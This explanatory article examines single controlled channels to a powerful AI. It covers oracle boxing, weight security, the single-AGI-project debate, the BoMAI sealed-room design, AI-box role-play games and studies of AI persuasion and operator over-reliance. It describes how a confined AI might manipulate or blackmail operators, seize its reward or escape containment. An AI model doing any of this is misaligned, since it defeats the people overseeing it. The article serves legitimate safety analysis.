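# Single controlled channels to a powerful AI system: who holds access, and how they fail or are captured

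## What a single controlled channel to an AI system is

A single controlled channel, or single channel, is an arrangement in which every exchange between people and an AI system passes through one controlled facility, where the system runs. To use it, people must either enter the facility or give a question to someone who works there, and the answer comes back the same way. Whoever runs the facility therefore decides who may ask questions, who sees the answers and when the system stops.

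The idea came from two groups. Theorists who feared that a very capable AI might work against its makers proposed confining it and letting it only answer questions. Security specialists, who worried mainly about theft and sabotage by people, arrived at similar restrictions. Nobody has publicly documented a frontier system (one of the most capable of its time) that works entirely this way, so most claims about how such a facility would operate are inferred from similar cases.

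### An example facility and its four powers

Suppose a government pays for one isolated site. The computers that run the AI are there, no cable or radio link leaves the building, and people can communicate with the system only from one terminal room, where a few operators enter questions and read the answers. Five keyholders decide whether to approve access and other major actions, such as a restart. The site's founders must choose how many of the five have to agree. A director runs the site and answers to the government.

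The health ministry wants to know which of six vaccine designs to test first, and sends a written request. The director accepts it and the keyholders approve. An operator types in the question and reads the reply. A reviewer strikes out a paragraph that could help somebody build a weapon, and a printed page goes back to the ministry. This small errand depends on four distinct powers:

- deciding who may ask, and for what purpose (the person or body that does this is the access authority);
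- seeing the questions and the answers;
- altering or withholding a question on its way in, or an answer on its way out;
- shutting the system off.

One person could hold all four powers, but they can also be divided. A technician who maintains the logs can read everything but can't let anyone in, and a guard beside the main power switch can stop the system without understanding its output. The separation matters because a safeguard on one power doesn't protect the others. Having five keyholders vote on access, for instance, doesn't stop an operator from rewriting a sentence before the page leaves the room. The ministry receives only that page and has no second route for asking the same question and comparing the replies. The lack of a second route is the practical difference between a single channel and an ordinary online service with strict rules.

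### Oracle AI and the box

Theorists call an AI system confined to answering questions an oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as an AI that does not act in the world except by giving answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a machine with no manipulators that people can reach only through text messages, perhaps inside a shielded cage in a concrete bunker, with explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the confined system as one that affects the outside world only by answering "over a single output channel". None of the three papers presents the box as enough, since the people who read the answers are open to persuasion.

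Writers in this literature treat the channel as a feature of the machine and say little about the institution around it, with its director and its list of approved askers. One of Armstrong's arguments shows why. He held that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI because groups with violently opposed values would still agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in the box and answers accurately. An autonomous AI would need somebody's values built into it, and the groups would fight over whose to use. This argument is persuasive as a point about engineering, but it also means that an oracle that is perfectly safe in Armstrong's sense would work as well for a tyrant as for a parliament. Armstrong did note that owners might use an oracle selfishly or destructively, but only in half a sentence before he turned to the dangers from the AI itself.

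The two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed to keep an oracle from manipulating its readers into releasing it have the same gap. In the first, the oracle's answer occasionally goes to an automatic checker and no person ever reads it. The oracle is rewarded only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by swaying a reader. In the second, the oracle may still prefer to escape, but it must choose from a short list of answers that its keepers believe are harmless, which in the extreme case are just "yes" and "no". Both designs withhold or limit answers for safety, but whoever runs the mechanism could also hide an answer to influence an election.

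### Model weights and lockdown

Guarding a terminal room does little good if the AI also runs somewhere else. A thief or careless employee could make that possible by taking the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why these need guarding. It cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, to run the model without restriction or monitoring. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These prices are old, but what matters is the gap between the cost of training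 a model and the cost of running a stolen one.

Lockdown means closing all other routes to the system: network links, remote use, unapproved visitors and copies. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for something close to it. "SL5", security level 5, is RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Under the draft, an AI company would work on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. Staff would enter windowless, shielded zones through pairs of interlocking doors. No wireless devices would be allowed inside, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The model's weights would be kept in inner enclaves, each in a single building. Each enclave's outgoing connection would have a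 physical bandwidth limit too low for the weights to be carried away, even if every other defence failed.

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach this level. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and their first draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Measures specific to an AI that works against its operators, which was the oracle theorists' whole concern, are left for later versions.

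Even a complete lockdown has two gaps. The first is knowledge of how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a model's weights are a single digital object that can be isolated, but the techniques behind it are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation. The example facility could keep every copy of its own model and still lose its monopoly to a rival who had learned how to build another. The second gap is the model's outputs, which Thiergart and colleagues list among the assets to protect because an adversary can use them to train an imitation. A facility can limit these outputs, but it cannot stop them altogether without losing its purpose.

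### Three arrangements that are easy to mistake for it

A single development project is one organisation that alone trains the most advanced models, however many people may use them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western efforts towards artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most intellectual work), suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. There would then be one developer and perhaps millions of users. Forethought does expect a single project to offer less access than rival projects would, since it would have no competitor to keep up with. The project could also later drop any promise of wide access, and so become a single channel. Single channels could also exist without a single project, if several competing developers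 each offered access to their best model through only one channel.

In a restricted release, such as those of 2026, a developer offers a model only to selected users, who may connect from many places. The developer decides who gets an account and can close it, so one party holds two of the four powers, much as in the example facility. But the developer does not control the user's end. A user at her own desk can save the answers, pass them to a colleague or use a program to send ten thousand questions overnight. If a guarded terminal room works as intended, an operator there can do none of this unnoticed.

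The last of the three is a company's private use of its own unreleased models. Because the public has no access, this may look like a single channel from outside, but any number of employees may use the model from their own workstations. Thiergart and colleagues expect this kind of use to become more important. They argue that once models can automate AI research, a developer will earn more of a model's value by using it internally than by selling access. Such use can be very different from a person asking an oracle questions. In their draft design, the models write and run their own experiments in confined parts of the network. A company could turn internal use into a single channel by making all its staff go through one room. It would then be its own access authority, with no government or other outside body involved unless the law required one. The draft already gives the company a similar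 but smaller role, since its own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the secure zone meets the standard.

### Hard cases

In a single controlled channel, both the AI and the terminals people use to reach it are inside the controlled facility. It is not enough that all traffic runs through the building that houses the AI and that the director can cut it off, because the same is true of a restricted release from a single data centre. A terminal in a ministry office across town therefore breaks the single channel, however few people have the password.

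The SL5 draft presents a harder case because it allows remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, if they meet the same physical requirements as the main site and connect to it over encrypted links. It seems reasonable to treat such an office as part of the same facility, so long as one authority guards both ends, keeps one record of the exchanges and can cut the link. The distance still adds risk, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance connections well enough against the most capable states.

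A site is not a single channel if the model's weights also exist elsewhere, even if its own terminal room is flawless. RAND makes the same point about theft: an extra, less secure copy defeats otherwise comprehensive security. According to a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights sometimes still sit on the hardware and laptops of AI companies' researchers, though the speaker expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. An encrypted backup in a vault is not yet a channel, because nobody can question a model that is not running, but it becomes one as soon as somebody has the decryption key and enough computers to run the model. The site's director may sincerely believe that the site is the only way to reach the model and be wrong, because inspecting the site cannot prove that no copy exists outside it.

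For the same reason, isolation does not by itself make a single channel. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the software company Palantir introduced a product that lets US government agencies run NVIDIA's open models on air-gapped systems. However closely an agency guards its installation, other people can run the original models because they are open. *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (Hindustan Times) describes a clearer case, open-source models from the Indian company ZenteiQ that need no network and can run on a mobile phone. These systems keep data from leaving, but a single channel must also keep the AI itself from leaving, which is possible only if nobody has published the model.

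Ten sites under one access authority, each with its own copy and its own terminal room, are ten channels. Someone who wants to ask a question may not notice the difference from a single channel, because a refusal at one site applies at all of them. The other powers are divided among the sites. Each site's staff reads its own questions and answers, so an asker with friends at two sites could compare replies and catch an alteration. A fire at one site leaves nine running, but an order to shut the system off has to reach all ten and be obeyed at each. A thief, however, has ten buildings to choose from. The ten sites therefore carry much the same risk of abuse by the authority as a single channel, but a different risk from accidents.

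### What stands in for the real thing

There is no facility of this kind to observe, so the evidence about single channels is mostly indirect, and each source fits only part of the arrangement. The theory of oracle AI concerns the exchange between the system and its reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence that wants to escape, which is useful for testing a design but not for predicting what a particular system would do. The debate over whether to have a single AI project bears on the concentration of power. It includes Forethought's note on a Western project, which tentatively concludes that merging efforts into one would be harmful on balance, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By their own description, the first is rough and the second is closer to work in progress. Conclusions from either piece apply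 to a single channel only where they don't depend on how many users the project has.

The security plans from RAND and from Thiergart and colleagues draw on interviews and workshops with specialists, some of them from the AI companies. They give the best available picture of what a lockdown would require, but they are designs, and neither documents a site that has run this way for years. The restricted releases of 2026 are the only stand-in in which real organisations granted and refused people access to frontier models. Their users connected from many places, so the releases provide evidence about the access authority but much less about the terminal room.

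## Why one channel might be safer than several

The case for a single channel comes down to four claims:

1. People can do great harm with the system.
2. Every route to the system is a route to that harm.
3. Fewer routes are easier to guard.
4. The people who guard the route are safer than the people they keep out.

If all four steps are true, closing every route but one should reduce the harm. The steps are reconstructed mostly from writing about a single AI project, and some of that writing's conclusions don't apply to a single channel.

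### People can do great harm with the system

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a report on what could happen if the US government took direct control of all development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes three dangers. People could misuse a model, for example to help develop new biological weapons. Developers could lose control of a powerful system that pursues goals of its own. Advances in AI could also upset the international balance of power and lead to military escalation.

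A single channel would be most useful against misuse, because the access authority can refuse someone who wants a weapon and a reviewer can strike out a dangerous paragraph. It helps against loss of control only to the extent that the facility contains the system. It might make escalation more likely, since a government that sees a rival restrict its best AI to one channel can't easily tell what the rival is doing with it.

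A single channel that stops people with bad purposes also slows down good uses, such as the health ministry's work on its six vaccine designs. How much that delay matters depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the system. Suppose one user could design a new virus in a week, while a thousand others would need two years to protect everyone against it. Their protection would come too late, so restricting access would be very valuable. If defenders could find and stop the threat within a day, wide access might be the safer policy.

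Davidson and Hadshar wrote Forethought's note on whether to have one Western AGI project, and readers debated it with them when they posted it on an online forum. One reader thought that attackers have the advantage, so that with equal resources, someone trying to destroy humanity would beat someone trying to protect it. The reader's evidence was mostly intuition, plus the observation that assassins have killed 8% of US presidents in office. In reply, one of the two writers thought it unclear which side AI would favour, and said that defensive technologies might arrive first. The writer agreed that some technologies shouldn't spread widely, but asked whether regulation and security could restrict only those. The same doubt applies to a single channel, because it restricts every use to stop the few, such as designing a pathogen, for which the claim of great harm is convincing.

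### Every route to the system is a route to that harm

Any terminal that can return an answer can return a harmful one, but some terminals let through much more harm than others. An agency that closes four terminals where a reviewer reads every page, and keeps a fifth that nobody reviews, has probably increased its risk even though it has fewer terminals.

Extra routes are most dangerous when different people control them. If three sites each decide whom to admit, someone refused by two can still get in at the third. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry about AI development, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

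One of the forum readers made a related argument about AGI projects, comparing each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of good balls (AIs that do what people intend) and bad ones (AIs that don't). The reader believed that a bad ball does more damage than a good ball can repair, and concluded that humanity should draw as few as possible. At the reader's example risk of 5% per draw, five independent draws give about a 23% chance of at least one bad ball. But this argument is about how many systems people build. Five terminals connected to one model all use the same draw, so closing four of them doesn't change the chance that the model is bad. The argument favours a single channel only where each extra channel would come with a separately trained model.

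One author answered that one good project might save the rest. It could share a method for making AI reliably do what people intend, produce experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking systems, or show that careful development can be profitable. The reader thought that, if they happened, the first would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the second 30% and the third 20%, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

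Extra routes to a single system can also have benefits that a count of routes leaves out. They let people compare answers, and scientists at a second site may notice dangerous behaviour that staff at the first have missed or kept quiet about.

It also leaves out other systems. Guarding one AI achieves little if an equally capable one is open to everyone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that a government project might end up with so much of the necessary computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Unless something like that happens, people who are refused access can go to another developer.

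### Fewer routes are easier to guard

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could get in. Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, examines whether centralising AI development would shrink it. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western projects, or shutting down all but the leading one, so that only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

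A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would have more money for security than any of the separate projects, and probably access to the best protection the US government can provide. Other things being equal, it would probably be more secure.

They think other things would probably change too. Some of the attack surface depends on the number of projects, but some depends on the total number of people and buildings. In a forum reply, one author imagined three companies with 100 employees each. The government merges them to beat China, adds a lot of money, and ends up with a project of 1,000 people. The merged project has one security system instead of three, but a spy has more than three times as many employees to bribe or deceive.

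The merged project might also provoke more serious attacks before its defences were ready. A forum reader objected that this compares a strong system with weak ones. The reader argued that a thief's incentive depends on what the model can do, so a fair comparison would hold the model's abilities fixed, and the single project would then be safer because it has better security. The authors changed the word "incentive" to "motivation" in response, but replied that if China's leaders saw the United States stake everything on one project, they would conclude that AGI mattered more than they had thought and would try harder to steal it, even if the model were no better. This reply is plausible, but it depends on why the government merges the projects. The authors conceded that a merger for safety would be different, though they thought it much less likely than a merger to beat China.

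Another reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, since a thief needs only one copy. A co-author replied that each project needs only to be secure enough, even if several are less secure than one would be. The co-author expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at RAND's security level 4, and maybe at level 5, though RAND thought level 5 was still out of reach at the time.

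Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but also a more tempting target, and they can't tell which effect is larger. They are more confident that centralising would stop weaker thieves than that it would stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive.

### Racing and the verdict on one project

The number of projects also affects how fast they go. Developers who fear a rival will overtake them have a reason to neglect safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race between the United States and China would probably leave less time for safety research, make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it, and encourage secrecy, so the public would hear less about the risks.

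With one Western project, there would be no Western rival to race. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help, though perhaps not much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation might slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and have a reason to publish safety research and sell safer products, at least where customers can tell the difference.

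A single project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen it, and a long lead would let the United States slow down when the technology becomes dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large central project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause. A forum reader pointed out that someone who wants more time for safety research should count the bureaucracy as an advantage, and one of the authors called this reasonable.

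Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would be worse overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would narrow access to the best AI, leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and tie the project more closely to the government. They call this guess very uncertain, and they think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. By the end of one long exchange on the forum, the person defending the note thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

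Whether to centralise depends largely on how likely an AI takeover is. The authors put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of people) below 10%, lower than many others do, and had not modelled how to weigh it against the danger of a human dictatorship. A reader objected that the whole conclusion depends on this. The authors replied that even with a much higher figure it would be unclear whether to centralise, since a merger could intensify the race with China and so raise the risk of a takeover.

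### Applying the note to one channel

The point about fewer security systems applies even more strongly to a single channel. If all the terminals are inside one facility, the project doesn't have to worry about every customer's computer and password, as it would if it sold access online.

A single channel may be hard to keep small, because one room that serves a whole country will have a long queue. The director can refuse most requests and keep the staff small, or add operators, reviewers, technicians and terminals until the site is larger than the several it replaced. A small site is easier to guard, but it turns away more people who could have done some good with the system.

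The motive for an attack is probably also stronger. Whoever steals the only copy gets something that nobody else outside can use, and a saboteur who destroys the only site takes the system away from everyone. But one site is easier to stop. If there is a single project, fewer people have to be convinced that a pause is a good idea, as a forum reader noted, and with a single channel those people may all be in one building.

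Most of the note's argument about racing doesn't apply here, because it depends on how many developers there are. Three companies that each offered their best model only through a single controlled channel would still be racing. If anything, a company whose customers had to wait for access would be under pressure to loosen its restrictions more than its competitors did.

Someone who rejects a single AGI project because it concentrates power has more reason to reject a single channel, unless several developers each have their own. Forethought's way to limit a central project's power is to let other companies sell access to the project's models. On the forum, one co-author imagined a project that does only pre-training and safety testing, with more than five companies handling everything afterward. A single channel rules this out, because each of those companies would be another route to the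 model.

### An operator sealed in with the system

The most literal published design for a single guarded route comes from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They were worried about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward, a number that expresses how satisfied people are with it. A capable enough system could earn the most by seizing control of whatever hands out the reward and disabling anyone who might interfere. The design, called BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), is meant to make such a plan pointless. It works like this:

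1. An operator enters a room that contains the computer and starts an episode. The only door locks.
2. The system shows text on a screen. After each message the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a set number of steps, or when the operator presses a button to open the door. If that happens early, the system gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
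4. The operator leaves. Nothing more happens until an operator comes in and starts the next episode.

The system chooses its actions to maximise the expected total reward from the current episode alone. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. A plan to gain power outside therefore can't raise the total, and Cohen and colleagues call such a system "unambitious".

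The reasoning fails without the sealed room. If the operator could leave during an episode, or send a message, the system might benefit from persuading him to do something outside that raised its reward before the episode ended. In a longer version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter include a variant that earns its score by helping the operator make better predictions. They warn that without the room, even this system would have a reason to seize power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

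This does not depend on the operator's vigilance. Both versions describe having a person in the loop as "not a safety measure". The operator is there because some tasks, such as judging a research proposal, need a human to score them. The room would be a glass chamber inside layers of concrete and near-vacuum. The authors believe a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

The safety result is a theorem about what happens eventually. It assumes that the room does not leak, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the system considers. To meet the last assumption, the system is designed to consider every world that a computer could simulate, so no real computer could run it.

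The hardest assumption concerns what the system comes to believe about its reward. It could learn that its reward is whatever the operator gives, or that it is whatever number the computer has stored, which someone might alter later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the past equally well, but under the second the system might gain by tricking the operator into arranging the tampering after he leaves. To favour the harmless hypothesis, Cohen and colleagues give each one a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the memory it needs to predict events during an episode and β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory use more heavily. They assume that an accurate hypothesis in which the reward depends on what the system causes outside needs more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. If so, the probability that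 the system eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

To support this assumption, they compared successful programs on ten simulated control tasks and found that larger tasks tended to go with larger neural networks, which ranged from 8 to 1,600 units wide. They say this shows only that the assumption is testable. For the period before the system settles on harmless hypotheses, they argue informally that it should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

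More questions remain open once the operator leaves. The system earned its reward by convincing him, and a convincing answer can be wrong. It has no incentive to cause damage outside or to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues argue that if the system tried to blackmail the operator by threatening such damage, he could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. That works for a threat he knows about, but they also say he could become the system's agent without knowing it. If the operator wants a weapon and rewards good weapon designs, the theorem offers no protection from him.

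The theorem also doesn't establish how many rooms there should be. Cohen and colleagues mention that many copies of the system could share one human mentor, who shows the system how to act during its early episodes. Ten sealed rooms would seem to satisfy the assumptions as well as one. The design gives a reason to seal every route completely, but not to have only one.

### The guards are safer than the people they keep out

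Even a well-guarded channel makes the world safer only if its guards are less dangerous than the people it keeps out. The guards include everyone who holds one of the four powers, so the operators and the reviewer count as well as the director and the keyholders.

An objection is that somebody has to choose the operators. Those in the example facility are trustworthy if the director chose well, the director is trustworthy if the government chose well, and so on. One forum reader, writing shortly before a new US president took office, gave up weighing the benefits of a single American project because they expected him to appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. Other readers disagreed, but the example shows how quickly the claim that the operators are trustworthy can become false. A government may take years to build a facility and close the other routes, and then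 an election can change in a day who appoints the director.

The best reply is that the people who hold access only have to be safer than the people they exclude, who include every terrorist and hostile spy agency in the world. If everyone has access, one very bad user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A few dozen known people can be vetted, watched and dismissed, which is impossible with millions of strangers. So even a mediocre way of choosing them could be better than letting everyone in. The system also doesn't have to depend on one perfectly reliable person if bodies with different interests must all agree on an appointment and any of them can reverse it.

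This is a strong reply when the danger is an outsider with a plan for a virus. It is weaker when the danger comes from the guards, because their position lets them do more damage. Suppose careful selection makes a guard ten times less likely than an outsider to abuse the system, but sole access lets a guard do a hundred times more damage. The expected harm per person is then ten times higher for the guard. These numbers are invented, but the difference in damage could easily be large, because a corrupt guard at the only channel faces nobody else with the same tools, unlike an abuser with one of a million accounts.

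A single project could drop its safeguards as well as its promise of wide access. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that came close to guaranteeing that such a project would respect its checks and balances once it was very powerful. By then, the guards may be able to ignore a selector who has the formal power to dismiss them.

For people who fear the AI more than they fear any government, even quite bad guards can be worth having, provided the channel really does contain the system. One forum reader wanted neither a defence official nor a private company to control humanity's future, but preferred almost any group of humans to an AI that nobody controls. One of the authors replied that it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

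## The person who talks to the system

Only the operators exchange words with the AI, so everyone else depends on their account of what it said. Yet they have the least formal power of the people who guard a single channel. They don't choose who may ask a question, and they can't order a restart.

In the example facility, the operator may have swapped two of the six vaccine designs while typing, or left out a caveat because the reply was long. The health ministry has no second channel for checking what the operator passed on. The facility keeps a log, but it helps only if someone other than the operator reads it and knows enough to notice a problem.

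### Why operators are a weak point

*Thinking inside the box* counts the people around an oracle among the weak points in its confinement because they make mistakes, are drawn to power, and can be manipulated. Competition makes all three problems worse. An operator whose government believes it is a month behind a rival has less time to check an answer, more to gain from private use of the system, and a stronger motive to listen if the system offers a way to catch up.

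An operator can make mistakes even when the system is harmless. An operator may also be tempted to use the system to gain power, a problem that belongs with the other ways of capturing the channel. The system itself may manipulate the operator, and choosing honest operators doesn't solve this. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that altruism is no defence, since a very capable system could offer an end to poverty or disease as easily as a private reward.

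*Thinking inside the box* proposes replacing personal judgement with bureaucratic procedure and automating part of it. In the example facility, operators might have to enter questions on a fixed form, software might reject any question outside the approved purpose, and a rulebook might list everything an operator may do after reading a reply. Such rules should prevent many slips and leave less room for one person's whims. However, no rulebook covers every case, so somebody must be able to grant exceptions, and that person becomes the obvious target for persuasion. Staff who follow a checklist may also stop thinking about what they are reading. Bureaucracies have many rivalries and institutional weaknesses, which Armstrong expected a superintelligent oracle to exploit better than any human could.

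### The role-play experiments

The classic evidence that someone could change an operator's mind comes from a game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, was arguing with people who thought that a sealed computer with one text link to its programmers would be safe. He offered to play the AI in a private online chat while a doubter played the gatekeeper deciding whether to let it out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, and won money if he still refused to release the AI. Both players agreed to reveal nothing except the result. Yudkowsky won the first game in March, with 10 dollars at stake, and the second in July, with 20 dollars at stake.

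He played three more games for larger sums after people began offering stakes of up to 5,000 dollars. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. Armstrong mentions only the 10-dollar reward, but his figure of three gatekeepers persuaded out of five must cover both sets of games.

Five games are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, which they weren't, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. After the first two games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, but he thought his later opponents were mostly curious. Another player, who writes as Tuxedage, won a game, then accepted the two highest bidders as opponents and lost to both. Because the conversations are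 secret, nobody else can judge whether the same arguments would work on a trained operator. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules made the gatekeeper's task easier than a real operator's in one way, because the AI player won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily released him. Tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous blueprint didn't count, though a real operator could do great harm by passing one on while the system stayed in its box. The rules also made the task harder, because the gatekeeper decided alone and couldn't consult friends or a committee, whereas a real facility could require consultation. Yudkowsky suggested a version with several gatekeepers but left it for others to try. In the games, some people who had felt certain they would refuse still gave in to a human opponent within one conversation.

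### How persuasive current systems are

Researchers now have much better measurements of how AI changes ordinary opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

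Compared with the control group, people who talked to an AI persuader moved about 13 points towards its position. The human persuaders, most of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000, did less well:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
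| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

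The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time. Its advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

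A single channel could copy these limits, since the facility controls how much text reaches the operator and how fast. Armstrong had already suggested a stricter version, an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and expected it to need much longer to manipulate anyone. But the slowed AI in the experiment was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, so the operator would face that level of persuasion every day while getting less information.

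### From strangers to trained operators

An operator should be harder to persuade than these participants. He knows he is talking to an AI, which the participants were not told. He has been trained, and he may lose his job or go to prison if he breaks a rule, whereas the participants stood only to change an opinion or lose a pound. Expertise may also help a little, since the AI's lead over the human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Persuading an operator to hide a reply from his director should also be harder than persuading a stranger to think better of a policy.

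An operator might spend a thousand hours a year with the system. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but an operator would have many. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

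*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset for studying repeated exposure, comes a little closer to an operator's situation. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with an AI over four weeks. That is still very different from working for months beside a system that might gain something by winning its operator over. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their AIs to persuade, so their results show how well a system can persuade when told to, but leave open whether one would try to persuade its operator unasked.

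### Dependence

An operator can also stop checking a system's answers even if the system never tries to persuade him of anything. After five hundred correct answers, checking the next one seems like a waste of time, and a director with a queue of requests may well agree. Proof that the system is honest wouldn't remove this risk, and would probably make people check even less.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The product was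 imaginary, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how they work with a real tool. Still, it suggests that hiring experts as operators would make them less likely to accept wrong advice but wouldn't solve the problem.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people come to notice a bad adviser. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. Some had an AI that kept giving correct advice, and others had one that kept giving wrong advice. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they ended up following the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the inaccurate AI 48% of the time and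 the accurate one 38%.

Feedback didn't protect participants from an AI with a good record. In the first experiment, which included feedback, the last conversation for each of the 123 psychology students was about a question they had felt unsure about. For 24 of them, the AI adviser had been right four times and now argued for a false answer. It persuaded 96% of this group. An operator who knows the subject well would probably resist more often, but people send questions to an oracle largely because they are unsure of the answer.

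Students who noticed that their AI adviser was often wrong rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely causes, although the researchers had told the AI to mislead them. An operator with the same doubt wouldn't know whether to report a fault or an attack.

A single channel often resembles the condition without feedback. The health ministry may wait a year to learn whether the recommended vaccine works, and if it does, nobody may ever test the other five vaccines. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions and performed worse.

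People can use AI advice better when they have a reason to be accurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with AI advice and nothing at stake answered more questions than those without it, but got fewer right. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overruled it more often, which partly corrected the problem.

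Evidence from ordinary work also suggests that people don't always adopt what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But those doctors could question and examine the patient themselves, which an operator asking about an untested vaccine can't do.

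The operator's superiors can become dependent on the system too. Armstrong warned that an oracle might become so important to the economy or society that nobody would dare turn it off. In the example facility, the director could still order a shutdown, but by then the ministry may have let go the scientists who used to compare vaccine designs. Nobody would be left to do that work without the system or to check its answers.

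### Rotation, pairing and outside review

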